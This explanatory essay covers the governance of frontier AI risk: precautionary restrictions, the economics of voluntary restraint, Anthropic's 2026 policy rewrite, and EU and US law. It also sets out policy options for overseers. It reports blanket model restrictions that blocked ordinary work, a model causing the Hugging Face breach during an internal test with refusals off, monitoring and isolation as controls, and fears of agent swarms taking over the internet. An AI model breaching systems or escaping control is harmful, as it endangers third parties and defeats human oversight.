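Restrictions can slow safety research. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed the jobs one by one. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which limited the delay. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's answers about advanced AI development less useful, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. This could hinder someone building a dangerous system, but it could also hinder outside researchers who study how to control such systems, because they often need the same technical help. There are no public figures on how much safety work either measure delayed.

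### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

Critics of early restriction often argue that repeated false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, other things being equal, expected deaths from a tornado between 1986 and 2004 were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their impressions of the local rate were inaccurate. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual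 local rate did not predict whether people took protective action. The effect is plausible and may be large, but studies have not found it consistently.

These findings apply only partly to AI. People learn within an hour or so whether a tornado has arrived, while most precautionary restrictions on models have ended without anyone learning whether the model was dangerous. The public may therefore count an unsettled case as a false alarm because no disaster followed. A household also chooses whether to take shelter, but a developer's restriction applies to users whether or not they believe the warning, so lost trust would do more damage among the executives and officials who decide on the next restriction. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI.

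A developer can reduce the risk by claiming no more than it knows. A company that calls a model dangerous and then finds it harmless has to retract its claim, but OpenAI's first statement about Astra would have remained accurate even if later tests had cleared the model.

### Restrictions that outlive their reason

A provisional limit can stay in place without anyone deciding to keep it. Whoever lifts it may take the blame if an attack follows, but nobody takes the blame when it keeps a researcher from making a discovery. Engineers may also carry the old classifiers over to a newer model by default. Leaving the limit in place is the easiest course unless an exit rule makes somebody responsible for reviewing it.

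Commercial pressure can counter this when many customers notice the restriction. Fable 5 blocked users from looking for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 allowed it, which helped cut the cyber safeguards' interventions per session by about 60%. In early tests of Fable 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about another 60%. If the two measurements are comparable, Fable 5.2's safeguards intervene about 16% as often as Fable 5's did.

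Limits that affect fewer people, or that need official approval to end, may last longer. In September, two months after the government lifted its export controls, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to give more organisations access. The caution may have been justified, but when a company and a government share responsibility, each can more easily wait for the other to act.

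Supporters of early action reply that developers will soon need the safeguards anyway. The findings on Anthropic's later models partly support this, since a 2026 model did have an ability much like the one the company had feared in Claude Opus 4. But how much a false alarm wastes depends on how soon a later model crosses the threshold. Suppose safeguards cost 12 units to build, and another 1 unit a month in computing and blocked work. If the first model turns out to be harmless but its successor crosses the threshold six months later, the false alarm wastes only 6 units, because the developer would have needed to spend the 12 anyway. If no successor crosses the threshold for five years and nobody lifts the limit, the false alarm wastes 60 units, and the developer also pays to build the safeguards years early.

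The reply is therefore a stronger argument for building safeguards early than for switching them on early. Switching them on early, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, still has a benefit, because it is safer to find their faults in use before a model has clearly crossed the threshold. But a short trial on part of the traffic, or one that records what the classifiers would have blocked without blocking it, could reveal many of the same faults with less disruption to users.

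### The costs of acting late

A developer that prepares late may have to restrict more people than it would have otherwise, and some of what users and researchers experience as excessive caution comes from this. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 because it had not yet trained a classifier that could reliably separate harmless requests from risky ones. It explained that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. OpenAI's halt to code execution after the Hugging Face breach was similarly broad, and the company wrote that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the isolation had already been in place, OpenAI could probably have kept more of that work running.

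Other late action cannot work at all, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has released. Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA much as language models learn from text, have left data on viruses out of training because they worried about the abilities it would give the models. If that data is still online, someone else can further train a released model on it, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Nobody has a reliable count of the harm that released copies have caused.

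Waiting for a declaration can also allow harm from a model that is actually below the threshold. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, not Critical. That rating may still be correct, because a model can break into one company's systems without meeting the definition of Critical. An account of late action that counts only missed threshold crossings would therefore omit this breach.

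The breach exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules, which required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, while the harm came from a test inside the company. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest training runs, and did not cover all the work in which models used tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but it was not using them in the test. Testers often have to switch off refusals to see what a model can do, and they then need some other protection, such as isolation or a monitor that can stop the test.

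OpenAI separated some safeguards from the Critical declaration. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds monitoring overhead for models it has never declared Critical. Lowering the Critical threshold would be too broad a response to a failure in one kind of internal work, because it would apply the strictest safeguards to every model at the new level.

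## Whether voluntary restraint can hold under competition

The monitoring OpenAI added after the Hugging Face breach uses computing power that a less careful rival could put into better models. If the monitoring prevents a disaster, the rival benefits too. Restraint is therefore a collective-action problem, because each developer bears the full disadvantage of holding back while the risk depends on all of them. Developers also find it hard to see what the others are doing. In November 2026 OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

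### When restraint is stable

Suppose two developers each earn 10 units if both hold back. If only one races ahead, it takes 4 units of business from the other. Racing also risks accidents, lawsuits and public backlash that hurt both developers. If the risk is additive, each developer that races reduces both developers' earnings by 3 units each. If it is a weakest-link risk, one careless developer can do most of the damage, so each developer loses 6 units if one races and 8 if both do.

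| This developer | Its rival | Earnings with additive risk | Earnings with weakest-link risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 11 | 8 |
| Holds back | Races | 3 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 4 | 2 |

With additive risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing earns 11 rather than 10 if the rival holds back, and 4 rather than 3 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and earn 4 each, although they would earn 10 each if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it. A penalty of 2 units for racing would help, because racing would then earn 9 rather than 10 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 3 if the rival races.

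With weakest-link risk, each developer does best by copying its rival, so restraint is stable if both expect it, and so is racing. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a developer should hold back when:

10q > 8q + 2(1 − q)

This is true when q is above 50%. If an inspector's reports raised a developer's estimate of q from 40% to 60%, the developer would change its decision even though no one's costs had changed.

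Restraint can survive without any agreement when it costs little. If a developer that raced alone won only 2 units of business, it would do better to hold back, even with additive risk. This fits Anthropic's experience. Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse on its own, at what it considered a reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. For protection against the most capable state attackers, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from national security agencies.

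Companies also compete more than once. With additive risk, a developer that breaks an agreement gains 1 unit in the first round, but loses 6 in every later round if its rival stops holding back too. Keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one in seven. The calculation fails if the rival doesn't notice the breach, or if one round can give the winner a permanent lead, which some people expect from AI that builds its own successors.

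The example leaves out any commercial advantage from being careful. Amodei believes this advantage is strong and calls the result a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks even the best current practices are inadequate. Easier hiring is probably enough to reward a company for a publication policy or testing programme, but it is less likely to make up for months of lost sales.

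### The incentive not to declare

A developer that declares that its model has crossed a capability threshold may have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work, so it has a reason to find that the model is still below the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its own framework. A developer could avoid a declaration without lying, for example by testing less thoroughly, interpreting mixed results favourably or waiting for another study.

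Suppose a developer would lose 20 units by taking on the duties that follow a declaration. If it crosses the risk threshold and stays silent, there is a 30% chance that someone exposes it, and it would then lose 40 units through penalties and damaged trust. Staying silent therefore loses it 12 units on average, which is 8 fewer than declaring.

Precautionary restriction can remove the incentive to stay silent about crossing a risk threshold. If the developer has already put most of the safeguards in place because it could not rule out a crossing, declaring one might add a loss of only 5 units. The expected loss from staying silent is 12, so the developer does better by declaring.

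But precaution can also make silence safer. A developer that has openly said it cannot rule out a crossing has hidden very little. If someone later shows that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer can point to its safeguards and might lose only 10 units. By staying silent, it then loses 3 units on average, again less than the 5 it would lose by declaring, and it can leave the question open indefinitely.

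OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ever determined whether the models they restricted as a precaution in 2025 had crossed the risk threshold. Users may be just as safe without a formal finding, but other developers and governments are worse off because an unresolved doubt gives them little reason to act.

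Precautionary restrictions therefore seem to remove a developer's incentive to delay a formal declaration only if delay has consequences for the developer. A framework could impose every duty that follows a declaration, including outside review and notice to the government, whenever the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer would then avoid none of these duties by postponing the declaration. A framework could also set a date by which the developer must publish either a finding or its reasons for not reaching one.

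A company can also avoid burdensome duties by making them less demanding. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy and removed some of the duties instead.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic had hoped that its original policy would push its staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and help create agreement about when the risks called for joint action. It expected to be coordinating with governments by the time models reached the highest levels. In February 2026, the company judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had built better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to create agreement, and governments had moved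 slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The company concluded that it could not meet some of its higher requirements alone. It also argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The main changes, most of which Williams and Freund describe, were these:

| Part of the policy | After the rewrite |
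|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
| Security against theft of the weights by state-level attackers | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A strong argument that a model at certain thresholds will not make catastrophe significantly more likely | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| The implied commitment to pause if safeguards fall short | Removed |
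| Safeguards specified for two levels beyond current models | Specified only for the next level |
| Reports on overall risk every three to six months | New commitment |
| A public list of safety goals | New, but the goals are not binding |
| Matching a rival's more effective safeguards | New commitment to make a significant effort, if the costs are comparable |

Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research. The old policy had a lower threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has only the higher threshold, the doubling of AI progress, and commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals on its public list. Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026.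 This is what we would expect from the incentive argument, but one declaration is not enough to show that the milder duties led to it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges that dropping the implied commitment to pause was its biggest change. He defends it partly on political grounds. Support for slowing AI was well below what he had hoped for, and he feared that a company that stopped work over ambiguous evidence might seem to be crying wolf and lose credibility it would need later. Karnofsky also says he always saw if-then commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and that his earlier writing discussed exceptions for cases where rivals did not cooperate.

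Some critics call the change a broken promise. One says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others say people chose jobs partly because they believed it was binding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. The critics' more general argument is harder to answer. If a company can rewrite a commitment whenever its leaders stop thinking it wise, the commitment only describes what they currently intend. This applies to the new commitments as well as the old ones.

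Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They had already thought a pause unlikely. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used an exception to avoid pausing, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because a company that relies on an exception has an incentive to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

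Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable but justifying deployment will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

Later events have partly contradicted the first concern. Anthropic held back some models and delayed pretraining in late 2026, although the new policy contained no general commitment to pause. But the company chose the timing and can end the delay when it is satisfied, whereas the old policy at least stated in advance what would require a pause. Williams and Freund seem right that admitting the limits of a promise is better than making one nobody expects the company to keep. The critics can also fairly complain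 that Anthropic let people believe for more than two years that its commitment was firmer than it was.

### Escape clauses

Anthropic's old commitment already had an exception in a footnote. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the policy's second version was much broader, applying if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

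Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer had suggested wording that was broader still in one respect. A company could stop following its commitments if a rival that did not follow them was close to building more capable models, even if the rival was not near any dangerous threshold.

An escape clause can support restraint. In the repeated game, a company holds back partly because it expects its rival to stop holding back if the company cheats, and a published clause makes that response credible. The clause also reassures a cautious company that it will not have to fall behind indefinitely. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether its rival's safeguards are equivalent. If two companies underestimate each other's safeguards, each could invoke its clause, and both would end up with weaker safeguards.

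Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give much the same result when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. When nobody knows, the new rule leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old rule would have kept the strong ones.

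A better clause would require evidence that an outsider could check, such as tests showing that a rival's released model has the dangerous ability and lacks the safeguard. It would also let the company remove only the safeguards that the rival's release had made pointless. If a rival sells a model that gives out dangerous biological advice, the company's filters on that advice may prevent less harm, but that is no reason for the company to relax the security around its own weights.

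### Whether early warnings are publicity

When a company calls its model dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of doing this with its pretraining delay. Amodei publicised the delay in an essay eleven days after the company's shares began trading, though the company had already disclosed it to investors as a business risk. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on schedule before the listing. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but Tech Trenches does not attribute the rise to the essay, because many funds also had to buy the stock that day as it joined a major index.

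The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had raised similar doubts in June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. He said he did not think the suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

One way to judge whether voluntary restraint can hold is to look at what companies have given up. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay, but Anthropic also continued smaller research during the delay, which will recover some of the lost time. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures,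 which measure how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive. Companies also have a motive to play down dangers that would delay a product, so it is hard to know which way their claims are biased overall. It is more useful to ask whether someone without a stake can check the evidence.

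Outside testers can check some of a developer's claims about a model it has held back. With access to the model, they can test whether it breaks into the kind of system the developer describes, and whether older or competing models do equally well. If those models do, the developer's warning was exaggerated. Testers can also attack the safeguards. They cannot learn from the model when a training run would otherwise have started, whether a forecast about the next model is reasonable, or why executives delayed a release. Answering those questions requires the company's plans, training records and internal messages.

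In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. That is reasonable, but the withheld material may include the records that would show whether a delay was real. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless someone specifies what happens when a company fails one.

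### Proposals for joint restraint

CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's argument in June that a slowdown would need the agreement of several leading laboratories in different countries. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter in favour of pacing development. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes a commentator's explanation that a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another supporter admitted that he had no idea how to pace development or measure the speed limit. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that there was still no formal agreement to slow down in August. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test the leading models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

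In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have gained little, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of capable agents from the weak models of the time. Current models are much better for this research, he argued, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

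His plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The same day, Altman agreed that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and promised to accept evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay.

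The companies kept releasing products after the endorsements. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that in early October, Anthropic released a cheap new model, OpenAI began a global rollout of a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced an AI agent for workplaces. The endorsements may still have been sincere, because pacing concerns the most advanced models and these launches were mostly about price and convenience. But an outsider could not tell from the companies' behaviour whether they had slowed down. Critics also called the informal agreement a cartel. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

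Pachocki made a more specific proposal on November 22, suggesting that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI. He expects models to gain important new abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. If two models predict a text equally well, each with a total error of 700, the one that splits the text into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56, so a simple limit would stop only the second. Developers could avoid this by dividing the error by the number of characters in an agreed text, but they would still need someone to run the test.

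Pachocki's plan also does not define the milestone or specify who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman's later statement did not fill these gaps or set a penalty for companies that break the limits. Amodei's second essay, published a few hours earlier, called for public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies this as the main difference between the plans, since OpenAI's relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Anthropic's relies on law.

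In the two-developer example, OpenAI's plan could work if the risk depends mostly on the least careful company and each company can see what the others do. If companies gain by racing even when others hold back, they also need a penalty for racing, which a voluntary agreement between competitors may be unable to impose. Amodei's plan is better suited to that case, though it depends on legislators acting in time.

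A company acting alone can gain only a small part of the time that Amodei wants. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A year is about nine times as long as Anthropic's delay, so a company that delayed for a year by itself would probably lose any lead it had. If all the US companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to another, but a year's delay could still use up their whole lead over China. Mowshowitz thinks that lead is larger than Amodei does, and both believe the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers.

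Amodei opposes a full pause partly because of competition, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would not, verification and penalties could help slow development, but they would not lead Anthropic to support a complete stop.

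## How laws act on predicted risk

No court enforces an agreement among developers to slow down, which is one reason Amodei wants the rules in law. Some laws already require developers to act before anyone has found a model dangerous, mostly by notifying an authority, running tests or publishing a plan. Few of these laws let an official hold a model back, and the clearest such power requires an apparent breach of the law as well as a risk of harm.

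### The EU's presumption from training compute

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the law relies on training compute. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission consolidated text, current to July 27, 2026).

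Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that line or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know early whether a model will pass it, because they allocate computing power before training starts, as *Recital 112* of the Act notes. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask providers to estimate a model's compute before its large pretraining run, and to keep monitoring compute use if the estimate falls below the line. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

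Suppose a company plans a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, spread evenly over 100 days, and settles the plan 30 days before the start. It must notify the Commission at least 16 days before training begins, although the model will not pass the compute threshold until day 25 of training. The forecast triggers only this notice. Once the model passes the threshold, the company must also evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but the company may still train and sell the model.

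This is a legal response to predicted risk because it relies on three predictions: that the model will pass the line, that a model past the line will be among the most advanced, and that the most advanced models pose systemic risks. The first is usually safe, since the provider controls the computing budget. The other two are less certain, and the provider can dispute them.

### Contesting the presumption

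A provider can send its objections with the notice. The model may be unfinished at that point, so the Commission accepts forecasts as evidence, including benchmark results extrapolated from smaller models. These forecasts deserve the same caution as forecasts of danger, because a provider's prediction that its model will score badly could easily be wrong.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot get a model removed from the class by promising good safeguards. The European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses a risk that the provider has to manage, though the safeguards can later count towards the provider's duties.

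Objecting does not suspend those duties. If the Commission rejects the objection, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. If it accepts the objection, they end only when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission takes three months to clear a model that has already passed the threshold, the provider will have met unnecessary duties for three months. But if objections suspended the duties, a provider with a weak case could avoid them for just as long. The Commission's approach seems right for testing and security, but it would be much harder to defend if it required providers to withhold the model.

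Before rejecting an objection, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. A provider whose objection succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

### Errors on both sides of the line

The presumption is likely to cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The legal definition refers to the most advanced models, so it rises with the frontier, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Before the August 2026 enforcement date, MLex reported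 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

The drafters suggested raising the threshold, letting providers contest the presumption quickly, or adding capability thresholds. Quick challenges would help most if only a small minority of models above the threshold were harmless. If most were harmless, the Commission would spend its time granting exceptions, and raising the threshold would be better.

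The presumption also misses some models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports using compute partly because developers can estimate it in advance and others can verify it afterwards, but acknowledges that performance sometimes leaps unexpectedly. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs and detect undeclared ones.

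The law leaves another gap when someone trains an existing model further. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Someone could add dangerous biological knowledge to an open model with far less compute. The original provider would still have duties if its model were in the systemic-risk class, but it could not control the modified copies.

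The Commission can correct some of these misses by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties begin when the provider learns of the designation. The Commission can do this only after somebody notices the model, so designation is a much weaker protection than a notice before training.

### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

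The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties. A provider that does not follow it must show that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories write a safety framework that sets risk tiers, similar to the capability thresholds in company policies, and describes the safeguards for each tier. They must include at least one tier that their current models have not reached, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

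The code also requires a signatory to estimate, for each systemic risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI's clause on models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability has no such requirements.

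Signatories must also run quicker tests during development, at points they set in advance by time, compute, stage of training or level of access. If a test or an incident gives cause for concern, they must examine the model more closely. They decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model based on whether its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. But each signatory defines "acceptable" in its own framework, so two companies with the same evidence could reach different decisions.

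The code makes the framework harder to delay. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If the company in the earlier example gave notice on the last permitted day, it would have to finish its framework by day 12 of training. It would then have five business days to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. Regulators would therefore receive its forecasts and planned safeguards before any test results for the finished model.

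### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Article 101 of the Act caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider for safeguards if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and for this the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less specific evidence for these stronger measures than for safeguards. A court would probably still expect strong reasons for a recall, but better drafting would have made this clear.

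If a provider offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. This could help keep precautionary restrictions in place. A developer that had voluntarily limited a model to vetted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber functions, could no longer lift the limit at will. But developers might offer less if they expected a promise to become binding, so the commitment should state when it will end.

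Since July 2026, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has allowed it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that, on a first examination of the evidence, the provider appears likely to have broken the Act.

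The Commission therefore could not use this power against a company that had met all its duties, even if an expert panel predicted that the company's next model would be dangerous. But the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad, so a company about to sell a model with weak safeguards might already be breaking it. The Commission could then use the weak safeguards to show a breach and the prediction to show that the case was urgent.

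The regulation also lets the Commission demand access to a model for its evaluations, including access to the weights and the same level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which should make it harder for the provider to prepare a model for particular questions. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

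The Act is likely weak on models that a company uses only for research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The guidelines narrow this exclusion by treating a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, so a company has duties from early on for a model it later sells. Those duties may not cover a model it never intends to sell in the EU, although the Hugging Face breach showed that a company can cause harm while testing models internally.

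### The precautionary principle in EU law

In a 2000 communication, the Commission set out how EU authorities should act when the science is uncertain. They should first evaluate the evidence as far as they can. Any measure they take should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with measures in similar cases, and based on the likely benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. It should also be provisional and reviewed as new data arrive. These conditions answer some of the philosophical objections to strong precaution, because they require authorities to consider the harm their own measures might do.

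The code for AI models recognises the principle and applies it mainly to identifying risks. Where data are too poor for a full assessment, signatories should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's wording to precaution, proportionality and the British safety standard of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, providers should strengthen their safeguards as the possible harm becomes more severe or more uncertain.

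The compute presumption meets the communication's conditions fairly well. It requires testing and security rather than a ban, and providers can object with new evidence. Designation meets the condition on review less well, because a provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider and must then give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with a new version in about three months, so a model could be obsolete before its provider could ask for a review. The wait prevents repeated weak requests, but a shorter wait for requests based on new test results would fit the principle better.

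### American state laws and the White House accord

California and New York base their rules on safety plans that developers write themselves. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model passes their thresholds. These capabilities include helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and escaping the developer's control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts compute the developer intends to use as well as compute already used. A developer can therefore have these duties before it finishes training its first such model.

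New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly identical text. Both states also require quick reports of serious incidents, when the risk is no longer just a forecast. New York allows 72 hours, and California allows 24 when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Both laws let the developer choose the thresholds, the tests, the pass marks and most of the response, which leaves room for weak frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from older high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

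The enforcement rules may discourage precise promises. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company could be fined for breaking a promise to restrict any model it cannot show to be below a threshold, but saying only that it "may consider" a restriction commits it to almost nothing. Public pressure might still push companies towards clear commitments, but a law setting minimum contents for frameworks would be more reliable.

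The penalties also differ greatly in size. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Main duty | How a developer can contest it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, reached or foreseen | Notify, then test and reduce risks | Object with evidence; duties continue | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
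| EU designation | Commission decision, possibly after an expert alert | Test and reduce risks | Ask for reassessment after six months | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Large developer of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish and follow a framework | Defend itself in court | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's | Nearly the same as California's | Defend itself in court | $3 million for repeat violations |
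| White House accord | Signing it | Internal controls and outside auditors | Not applicable, because it is voluntary | None |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. It adds no legal duty, since nobody can enforce it in court. But if one of its auditors found that a company had ignored its own framework, California would have evidence for a case under SB 53.

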